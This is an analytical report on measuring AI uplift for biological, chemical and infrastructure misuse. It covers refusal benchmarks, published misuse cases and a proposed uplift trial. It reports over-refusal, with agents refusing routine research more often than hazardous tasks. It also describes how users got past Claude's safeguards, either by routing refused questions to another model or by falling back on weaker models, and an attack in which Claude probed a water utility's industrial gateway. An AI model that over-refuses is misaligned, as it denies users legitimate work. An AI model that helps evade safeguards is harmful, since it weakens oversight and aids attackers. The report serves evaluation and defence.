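SecureBio's scientists noticed a similar boundary when they questioned pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its separate content filters, so the refusals came from the model itself. The model often turned to general frameworks and withheld details that someone could act on. SecureBio described the boundary as "appearing to track a conceptual–practical threshold". It concluded that this probably limits what novices gain, but that the model may still help experienced people choose a research direction or find the main bottleneck.

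Suppose two people each have a bicycle wheel that drags, and a model will explain only the concept that closing a quick release compresses the axle. A mechanic would know from this to loosen a cone slightly, but a beginner may not know which part the cone is, let alone how to adjust it.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose success requires choosing the right approach, with probability a, and carrying it out, with probability e:

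chance of success = a × e

Conceptual help raises a from 20% to 50% for both people. If the mechanic can carry out the repair 80% of the time, their chance of success rises from 16% to 40%. If the beginner can do so only 5% of the time, their chance rises from 1% to 2.5%. The uplift ratio is 2.5 for both, but the mechanic gains sixteen times as many percentage points.

The protection is weaker when novices can find the practical steps elsewhere. Once the beginner knows that the cones are the problem, they can find the remaining steps in Park Tool's guide. GPT-5.5 also gave SecureBio's scientists guidance on adapting existing protocols, which is actionable assistance even if the model never writes out the protocol.

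SecureBio's staff reported "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks" when they worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, although they still had to make up for its limited judgement. They used a helpful-only version, so their report mainly shows the kind of help to experts that safeguards need to block.

A developer mainly worried about experts could refuse conceptual questions too, but this would affect many more students, because students mostly ask conceptual questions.

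### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal is when a model declines a request it should answer. Most models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's 144 safe prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the refused questions were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones, rather than plainly ordinary biology.

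Even a low rate of refusing harmless questions affects many people, because most users have no bad intentions. If 100 of a million biology questions came from people planning harm, a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would refuse 66 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones. A model with Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores would refuse about 96 harmful questions and 237,000 harmless ones. Stopping 30 more harmful questions would therefore mean refusing about 227,000 more harmless ones. The real number of harmless questions refused would be smaller, since BioTIER deliberately includes many questions near the boundary.

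These numbers aren't enough to decide how strict a model should be. A student who is refused can usually find the answer in a textbook, while one harmful answer might contribute to an outbreak. But someone planning harm may switch to a more permissive model, and then the extra refusals achieve little.

Safety engineers have a stronger complaint than students about models that refuse by subject, because they have to understand how an accident could happen in order to prevent it. A model that avoids all discussion of a toxic chemical will also withhold advice on storing it safely. This is a good reason to judge the requested action separately from the substance. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) was partly a response to an older example of refusing by subject, in which an Anthropic model refused to discuss chemical methods for recycling plastic.

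Refusals may most affect researchers who use AI agents, because agents carry out long tasks in many steps and one refusal can end the task. If a model has a 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 independent steps, about a third of the tasks will fail (1 − 0.98²⁰).

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 61 routine research tasks adapted from published papers and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Depending on the model and the software running it, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Patrick Boyle, one of the benchmark's creators, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his "daily experience is one of frustration". His company uses these models for bioengineering, so he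 has an interest in fewer refusals, but the measured rates support his complaint.

These rates look far worse than BioTIER's, partly because the two tests define a mistake differently. Wintermute and colleagues' routine tasks include legitimate work with dual-use features. Under BioTIER's rules, models should refuse some work of this kind to the public and allow it only for verified researchers, so a refusal that Wintermute and colleagues count as an error could be correct on BioTIER. BioTIER's safe prompts are also generally shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones, which makes mistaken refusals easier to avoid.

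Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, try to separate good judgement from mere strictness. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ mainly in the target, which may be benign, borderline or dual use. Their measure of discrimination is

J = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused)

A model that refuses everything scores 0 (1 − 1), the same as one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Half of the 18 leading models often gave hedged, partial help with dual-use requests, which a count of refusals would miss.

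A high J shows that a model reacts to the target, but not that it distinguishes explaining from assisting, because the requested task stays the same within each set. Testing that distinction requires changing the task while keeping the target the same. The dual-use requests also have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing isn't always right. To check clear cases, Weidener and colleagues use a separate set of 15 requests, each asking for procedural or actionable output, "not merely explanatory" material. Eight models refused at least 95% of these, but three refused almost none.

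Developers can reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, and its answers to safe prompts barely changed. Over the same period GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive, so refusal scores soon go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

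### Files, photographs and drawings

Most of these tests use only typed text.

| Test | Subject | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| DualChem, Sehwag | Chemistry | Questions; the announcement doesn't mention images |
| ChemGuard-MS, Shao and colleagues | Chemistry | Names and text codes for compounds |
| BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues | Biology | Written prompts |
| RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues | Protein design | Written prompts |
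| BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues | Biology | Requests, mostly with attached files |

BioSecBench-Refusal comes closest to testing documents. Its attachments include protocols, datasets and files that describe genetic sequences or protein structures. Most refusals came from the developers' filters before the model had analysed the task, so the model's ability to read the attachments often could not affect the decision. For example, filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depended mostly on the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it.

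Better reading might therefore make safeguards more accurate and also make models more useful to someone with bad intentions. When asked to judge whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were simply given the task. The improvement is small and based on few unblocked runs. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that a later model, Grok 4.6, achieved the best balance so far between refusing disguised hazards and completing routine work.

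The gap in testing is larger for photographs and drawings. OpenAI tests Astra on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and finds its responses generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But OpenAI describes this as a test of disallowed requests in general, not of technical documents. SecureBio plans to add images and chemistry to BioTIER.

The public tests do not show whether models hold back as reliably when a user uploads a laboratory photograph, a chemical drawing or a scanned manual as when the user types the same request. They also do not cover engineering drawings or plant diagrams, so there is no comparable public measure of dangerous help or over-refusal for infrastructure and most weapons.

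## What records of real use show

Refusal tests use requests written by researchers, but developers can also see what people really ask for, and a few now publish some of the worst cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, is unusually detailed. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, biological research and conventional weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, it is the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

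### Five biological research projects

Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It withholds the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

| Research | Help the user sought | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Writing a grant application, later editing | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
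| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Planning, data analysis, interpretation, editing | Blocked high-risk requests on stronger models, so the user relied on weaker ones |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Drafting a complete grant application | Did not block it |
| Molecules from animal venom | Building a catalogue and design software | Mostly did not block it |
| Toxins | Redesigning them on a computer, progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

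The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked the grant application. Investigators looked further because the work was planned for a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had also set up another company's model to answer questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

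The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only two older or smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's own staff examined the exchanges, without a comparison group, and estimated that the uplift was limited and "primarily clerical". The help included study design, which isn't usually clerical work, so Anthropic may have meant that the models' contributions were basic.

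In the poxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus, but Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful for preserving or strengthening the virus's defences.

The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. They are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were researchers studying new compounds, largely for medical purposes. However, the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of some proteins vague in official progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so the bans don't establish that the research was meant to cause harm.

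Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, tells Volz that Anthropic doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". He does find such work at a military institution concerning.

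Others describe the cases more strongly. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, tells Volz that they are chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Vicens and Baptista (2026) write in the Reuters article *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic broke up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". The published evidence doesn't establish that anyone was developing a weapon, though Weber may know things about these programmes that he can't disclose. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

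### Rockets, drones and paperwork

The users' purpose is much clearer in the six conventional weapons cases, three of them in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the cases, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them. Anthropic says these people already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Volz writes that the context clearly points to the Houthi militia. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude for help finding out why. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude's answer helped, and it has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

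Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They tested the software in simulation and partly on real circuit boards. They claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to them, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. In China, one user produced a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a defence against torpedoes, with Claude acting as a hostile reviewer between drafts. Another built software for planning how to suppress air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

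The last two cases involved buying goods and gathering intelligence. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchasing documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such work is especially hard to detect because each request looks ordinary. A Chinese defence writer combined public sources to work out which component a foreign weapon probably used and who supplied it. Judge Warren worried about this kind of collation in the *Progressive* case.

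Anthropic found all four weapon-development projects through its own investigations. *Threat Intelligence*, its page about the team responsible, lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources as the ways the team finds misuse in general.

### Manuals and networks in attacks on infrastructure

The clearest public example of AI reading technical documentation during an attack on infrastructure comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations, including Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written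 by AI.

The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. According to Dragos, the attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the systems that run the physical plant, judged it an important target, researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

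In this case the model recognized something that its user apparently didn't, but a login page still stopped the attack. Dragos concludes that AI gave intruders no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but made that equipment easier for them to notice and left defenders less time to react. Cybersecurity Dive reports Gambit's finding that the attacker also compromised several of the campaign's victims by manual methods.

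In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, the industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps. The agencies explained that attackers can easily collect public information about weaknesses and then use the scripts to act on it (Drives & Controls, 2026). They said the scripts are "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" (TechRadar). The activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destruction, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. TechRadar also mentions a July attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, but doesn't attribute any part of it to AI.

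Anthropic reports that criminals who had used Claude to break into an energy company said they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic presents this only as the criminals' claim.

None of these incidents shows how much diagram reading alone helps an attacker. The model used in Mexico worked with documentation and network information, and none of the public accounts mentions a plant diagram. Diagrams may still be useful to attackers. A plant diagram would probably be most useful to an attacker who had already reached the controls and wanted to know what each one did, and the attacker in Mexico never reached them.

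Two espionage and surveillance cases reported by Anthropic come closer to showing misuse of AI to read technical material. A Russian group stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the product's design, parts and suppliers. Anthropic says the group used AI at every point in its operations, but its list of those uses doesn't include this analysis. A Chinese surveillance operation collected floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings, but Anthropic doesn't say that Claude interpreted them.

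### What the records leave out

Published cases can't show how common misuse is, because the number of cases a company detects depends on two unknowns:

detected cases = attempts × share detected

Ten detected cases could mean 20 attempts if the company catches half of all attempts, or 1,000 if it catches 1%. A rise in detected cases from one year to the next could mean more misuse or just better detection.

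The people who are hardest to detect may also differ from the rest. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones would make the work look legitimate. The virology platform used a service that doesn't retain conversations, which left investigators with less to examine. All five groups of biological researchers had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, which gave the company a reason to act against them whatever they were studying. A scientist who did similar work from an ordinary account in a permitted country might have attracted less attention.

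Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples. It has commercial interests in the subject. It concludes that developers should offer advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, which it already runs, and in the same publication it accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. These interests are a reason to seek outside confirmation, but they don't make the cases false. Anthropic did disclose some embarrassing facts, including that Claude wrote much of the code that helped the virology platform avoid Claude's refusals.

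The most serious gap in measuring uplift is that nobody observed the same people doing the same work without AI. Anthropic defines uplift in its hacking cases as the extra harm that AI makes possible, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. These criteria are reasonable, but the result is an estimate by investigators who saw only what happened with the model.

The cases give a few clues about what these users could have done without Claude. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that would still work without it. The researcher working on air defences also ran a model on an internal network, and the virology platform could use a competitor's model. Losing Claude might therefore have set some of these users back only a little, even if losing all AI would have set them back a great deal. But people went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, which suggests they preferred it to the alternatives.

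Finally, these accounts rarely describe the files that users uploaded. In the bird flu case, Anthropic inferred from the labels and descriptions of genetic data that the research group probably had physical access to the virus, so the researcher had evidently shared some information about real samples. But Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the biological researchers sent a photograph, figure or scanned page, or whether Claude read it correctly.

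### Possible and plausible attacks

Some weapons specialists think AI companies and governments pay too much attention to attacks that are merely possible. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine. They argue that the US government has lost many of the experts and forums that once kept such debates realistic. They want policy to rely more on records of actual incidents, and suggest that technology companies help pay for a University of Maryland database that lost its government funding in 2024.

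Past incidents support some scepticism. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about 1 in 5,800, involved a biological weapon.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, explain why such attacks might stay rare. They spent a year surveying and interviewing experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They divide the development of a weapon into research, acquiring materials, production, turning the material into a weapon, and delivery. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, and AI helps most with the early work done on a computer. It doesn't supply nuclear material or keep a biological agent alive until someone uses it. The experts also thought that people who need AI to answer basic technical questions probably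 can't put the answers into practice.

Bajema and Zarka add that ability matters only if someone intends to use it. Most attackers prefer methods they know, and conventional weapons are usually easier to obtain and control.

An incident from before the attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrates the material barrier. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, reports that the Pakistani nuclear scientist Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and showed him a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb. Al-Qaeda never built one, even though bin Laden had a drawing, an expert to explain it and, by his own account, suitable nuclear material.

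The sceptics have a strong argument about novices, and none of the disclosed cases contradicts it. Anthropic describes no untrained person who came close to making a biological weapon with Claude's help. But the terrorism figures leave out state programmes, count attacks regardless of how many people they killed, and mostly predate capable AI models. Bajema and Zarka also warned in 2025 that their assessment could change quickly.

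Many of the people in Anthropic's cases face lower material barriers, including scientists with access to laboratories, a group with rockets to test and researchers linked to defence institutions. Bajema and Zarka's experts had expected skilled, well-resourced states to gain the most from AI, and these cases show that such users want it. This gives some support to the objection that expert uplift matters more than novice uplift. Arnold and Mauroni had asked for evidence on actual use, and Anthropic's findings, published five weeks after they wrote, provide a limited version of it.

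The people in these cases wanted AI's help, but the records don't show that it made them succeed. The rocket test apparently failed, the bird flu project was at an early stage, and much of the Chinese weapons work consisted of proposals and simulations. The biological researchers' intent is unknown. The weapons developers' intent is clearer, but conventional weapons are ordinary work for a national defence industry, and many of these projects might have gone ahead without Claude.

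Skilled users can often interpret their own figures and drawings, and those in Anthropic's cases mostly wanted to write, program, plan and analyse faster. The attacker in Mexico benefited more from Claude's comprehension, because Claude recognised industrial equipment that the attacker apparently knew little about.

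## How an evaluator can measure the two separately

The Active Site trial let people send photographs to a model, but it had no group that used the same model without photographs. Anthropic's records of misuse have no comparison group. Neither source can show how much a model's reading of a document helps someone act on it. A randomised trial could measure this using a harmless object, such as a bicycle hub.

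METR explains why testing models alone is no longer enough, although it would be cheaper and faster. When models scored below experts, a test could help rule out a risk, but a score above experts doesn't establish that the risk is real. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise warns that cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic ones don't confirm. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure what people can do with a model as routinely as they report test scores. Of the nine evaluations on harmful tasks that they reviewed, four didn't state the number of participants and only one shared its data.

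### Three groups and two scores

The trial needs 300 people who have never repaired a wheel hub. Each gets an old front wheel, new bearing balls, grease, tools and the maker's exploded drawing, and has three hours to rebuild the hub. A computer randomly assigns the participants to three groups of 100.

| Group | Help besides the drawing |
|---|---|
| Drawing only | None |
| Text model | A model that accepts only typed messages |
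| Image model | The same model, which also accepts photographs and scans |

The difference between the image-model and text-model groups shows what the model's ability to read images adds. The difference between the text-model and drawing-only groups shows what people gain from the model's knowledge when they have to describe the drawing themselves. A trial without the text-model group could not separate these two effects.

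The two models should otherwise match, including in version and screen layout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that a better interface can produce a gain that looks like it came from the AI. The text-only model also has to reject PDF files, because software can turn their pages into images. People using it may still type out the parts list, as anyone with such a model would.

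Comparison with the drawing-only group shows what a model adds to a document, but it doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense, because most people can also search the web. To measure that, an evaluator should give all three groups a search engine with its AI answers switched off. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study, draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. Several stressed that a control group always has some technology, so a result means little unless the researchers say which.

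Participants will know whether they have a model, and people who expect AI to help may try harder or check less. This affects any comparison with the drawing-only group. It matters less when comparing the two model groups to isolate image reading, since everyone in them has a chatbot and nobody needs to know what the other group's chatbot accepts.

Cheating is a greater worry, because anyone could photograph the drawing with a phone and ask a different chatbot during a break. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest locked-down laptops, separate sessions for each group, and a chance at the end for participants to admit breaking the rules without losing their pay. Bonuses for success make participants more like a determined real user, but they also give the drawing-only group a reason to cheat.

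Each person receives two scores. For comprehension, they answer ten written questions, such as what the locknut does and how many balls go at each end, and pass with eight correct. They answer with the chatbot closed, because otherwise a high score might only show that they can copy its answers. Half of each group should answer before the repair and half after it, because questions asked before could give hints and questions asked after would partly test what people had learned from handling the hub.

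To score completion, a mechanic clamps the finished wheel in a fork, spins it and pulls the rim from side to side. The wheel passes if it turns freely without a knock. Each wheel is labelled only with a number, so the mechanic doesn't know which group it came from. The people marking the written answers shouldn't know the group either, so staff must first remove remarks such as "the chatbot told me". Two people should mark each answer independently, and the evaluator should report how often they agree.

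### What 100 people per group can show

The numbers below are invented, and they cover only the drawing-only and image-model groups.

| Invented result | Drawing only | Image model | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the comprehension test | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40 points | 28 to 52 |
| Completed the repair | 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 2 points | −7 to 11 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and each group has n people, the approximate 95% interval is

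(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For comprehension, the square root is 0.063, so the interval extends about 12 points either side of 40. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so people with the image model did understand the drawing better.

For completion, the square root is 0.044 and the interval is 2 points plus or minus about 9. The trial does not show uplift in completing the repair, but it rules out very little, because the data are consistent with the model cutting the success rate from 10% to 3% or raising it to 21%.

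If the model doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance would take about 200 people per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with the same reliability would take nearly 700 per group. Real trials are usually smaller than this invented one. The median sample among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people.

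If a developer summarised the second result as "no significant difference", readers might conclude that the model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. The evaluator decides beforehand what size of gain would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If that limit is five percentage points, the invented trial fails the test because its interval reaches 11. Even narrowing the interval to five points either side takes about 280 people per group when completion is near 10% in both groups.

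Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical test should be. Kelly and colleagues want new claims about AI's effects to meet a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, because early false alarms could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% level but want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. To detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, both rules require about 330 people per group, if Kelly and colleagues' rule is combined with the customary 80% chance of detection.

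An evaluator who can afford only 100 people per group and applies the 0.5% significance level would detect a real doubling about one time in five. The stricter level would therefore make a dangerous model more likely to pass. It suits someone who claims that a model provides uplift, but someone who claims that it doesn't should have to meet Vaccaro and colleagues' standard.

Besides recruiting more people, an evaluator can change the task or how it is scored. When only one beginner in ten finishes, most participants would have failed either way, so their results reveal nothing about the model's effect on completion. A small pilot would expose this problem, and the evaluator could then allow more time or a second attempt. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggest scoring the steps within a task. For the hub, these might be putting the right number of balls at each end, getting the wheel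 to spin freely in the hand, and getting it to spin freely in the fork. The evaluator has to choose these scores in advance, because otherwise they could be picked to make a disappointing result look better.

### Comparing only the people who understood

Comparing only the people who passed the comprehension test can mislead an evaluator about whether the model helped people act. Suppose that everyone who completed the repair had also passed the test. In the drawing-only group, 10 of the 40 people who passed completed the repair, or 25%. In the image-model group, 12 of 80 did, or 15%. By this comparison, the model appears to have made people worse at repairs, even though more people completed the repair with it.

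The 40 who understood the drawing without help probably had more mechanical sense on average than the 80, since the 80 include about 40 people who understood it only because the model explained it. Random assignment made the full groups alike, but selecting people by what happened afterwards undoes this. The same caution applies to the 12 successes among 29 people in the reanalysis of the Active Site trial.

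Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they went on to do. For image reading, this means the results for the image-model group should include people who never upload an image. In the Active Site trial, about 40% of the people who could upload images never did.

The result is then the effect of being able to upload images, which is smaller than the effect of uploading them. An evaluator can estimate the second effect by dividing the gain by the share of people who upload images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 65 of 100 people pass the comprehension test with the text model and 80 of 100 pass with the image model, and that 60% of the image-model group upload an image. If the option makes no difference to people who don't use it, the whole 15-point gain came from that 60%, so their average gain was 15 / 0.6 = 25 points.

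That assumption is reasonable here, because someone who never uploads an image has effectively used the text model. It would be much less reasonable for a comparison with the drawing-only group, since people who upload nothing can still get a lot of help by typing. The 15-point figure is also uncertain, with an interval of about 3 to 27, and the correction widens that interval proportionally.

### Where the design can still mislead

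A bicycle hub is safe to study, but success with it may not predict success on other tasks. Someone rebuilding a hub gets feedback within a minute, whereas many laboratory procedures take days to fail. Good instructions are also widely available online, so the text model probably knows how to rebuild a hub without seeing the drawing. In that case, the trial would show little benefit from images. It would help to add a second task with an invented mechanism whose drawing nobody has published. The text model would have to rely on the user's description, so any advantage from reading the drawing would be more likely to show up.

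Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more general method. Experts would rate each task on features such as complexity, the knowledge it requires and how long it takes, and a formula would use the ratings to measure how similar the tasks are. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In a worked example, the formula gives a harmless biology task an 88% chance of being a valid stand-in for a more sensitive one.

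The 88% offers little reassurance because it is based on values assumed for illustration. With the same values, a task with no similarity would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The threshold for validity is also low. It is a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, so uplift on one explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. The proposal is still useful because researchers can test it on pairs of harmless tasks, such as ones involving a hub and a pump bearing. But they can't directly confirm that it works between harmless and dangerous tasks without running the experiment that the stand-in was meant to avoid.

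Even a good stand-in covers only one pathway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warns that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

Participants may also use the model badly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who had run uplift studies said participants may not know they can upload pictures of their experiments. A short lesson would fix that, but it must not teach the task. The evaluator could show participants how to photograph a broken lamp and ask good follow-up questions about it. The drawing-only group should get the same lesson, so that any mechanical knowledge it teaches reaches everyone.

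How much training to give beginners depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Light training shows what typical beginners can do with the model today. Thorough training comes closer to showing what they could do in a few years, when people may be much better at using AI. The interviewee who warned about unstudied pathways also complained that safety studies often confuse these two questions.

The evaluation is also weak if the evaluator decides how much uplift would be worrying only after seeing the results. The invented completion result has an interval of −7 to 11, which rules out an uplift of 15 points but not one of 10, so the evaluator could make the model pass by setting the threshold at 15. The evaluator could also switch to whichever of the two scores gives the more convenient answer.

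An evaluator can fix this by registering the threshold and a single main measure before collecting data. For this trial, the main measure should be completion, because comprehension alone doesn't show that anyone can act. Since a public registration might reveal sensitive plans, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a confidential register and review the methods. A registered threshold may still be poorly chosen. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon set some of their thresholds in discussion with experts, and different experts might have chosen other numbers.

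The model may also change during the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model start to refuse many more requests although its name stayed the same. If an update reaches both model groups at once, the comparison stays fair but describes a mixture of two versions. If it reaches only one group, it can create a difference unrelated to images. The developer should therefore guarantee a fixed version until the last wheel is finished.

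By the time the results appear, that version will probably be out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests:

predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

The weights β₁, β₂ and so on would come from earlier trials, and evaluators would run a new trial when the prediction was high. This would save a lot of time, but there are far too few comparable trials to estimate the weights well. For now, an evaluator could give the new model the drawing, comprehension questions and participants' photographs from the old human trial. If the model's answers were much better, that would suggest the trial's result was no longer reliable, though it wouldn't show how much better people would do with the new model.

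### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers can check for these faults only if the evaluator describes the trial in enough detail. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth. DualChem's announcement similarly omits the number of people tested.

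STREAM is an attempt to fix this for tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a particular threat
- how its designers built and graded it
- how they got the model to do its best
- how the model performed
- how people or another comparison performed
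- how the developer interpreted the results

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Among other things, it has to state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before the test. It should also mention any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and two co-authors (2025) compared developers' reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. Gupta and colleagues write that no model report had satisfied STREAM's criteria. That was partly to be expected, since the three reports came out before the standard.

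STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can earn full marks if the report makes the flaws visible. It is also meant for tests of models alone, without human participants. An appendix gives provisional advice on reporting human trials, such as explaining how researchers recruited participants, trained them and discouraged cheating.

The 28 criteria don't specifically ask about images. A report on whether document reading helps people should add the following.

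| What to disclose about images | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Which groups could send photographs, PDFs or video | A PDF may give the model text as well as a picture |
| The largest image the model accepted, and whether software shrank bigger ones | Small labels may have become illegible |
| How many tasks included an image, with separate scores for them | An overall score can hide weak image reading |
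| Results for the same tasks without the image | The model may not have needed it |
| How many people sent images, and of what kind | Having the option is different from using it |
| How often the model refused requests with and without images | Refusals can look like poor reading |

The evaluator should collect this information from the start, since the Active Site researchers could count images for only some of their models. The report should also give comprehension and completion separately for each group, as counts with intervals. Otherwise a reader might mistake a 40-point gain in comprehension for a 40-point gain in the ability to complete the task.

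Some evaluation details should stay private. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sorts information about biological evaluations into three tiers.

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Who took part, which models, sample tasks, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and analysis |
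| Only those directly involved | Specific weaknesses of the model, private test data |

The tier for some items can change with the results. A sample task that is harmless while models fail at it may become more sensitive once they succeed.

Secrecy also lets a developer hide bad results. To address this, STREAM allows a developer to leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. This is better than asking the public to trust the developer, but it works only if the body has enough time and expertise to object. Kelly and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose any support from the company whose model they are testing, including free access to the model.

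An evaluator reporting on a trial of document reading should leave out any hazardous document or photograph, participants' conversations about it, and any method for getting past a model's safeguards. The report can still include the type of document, its number of pages and images, and how well each group did.

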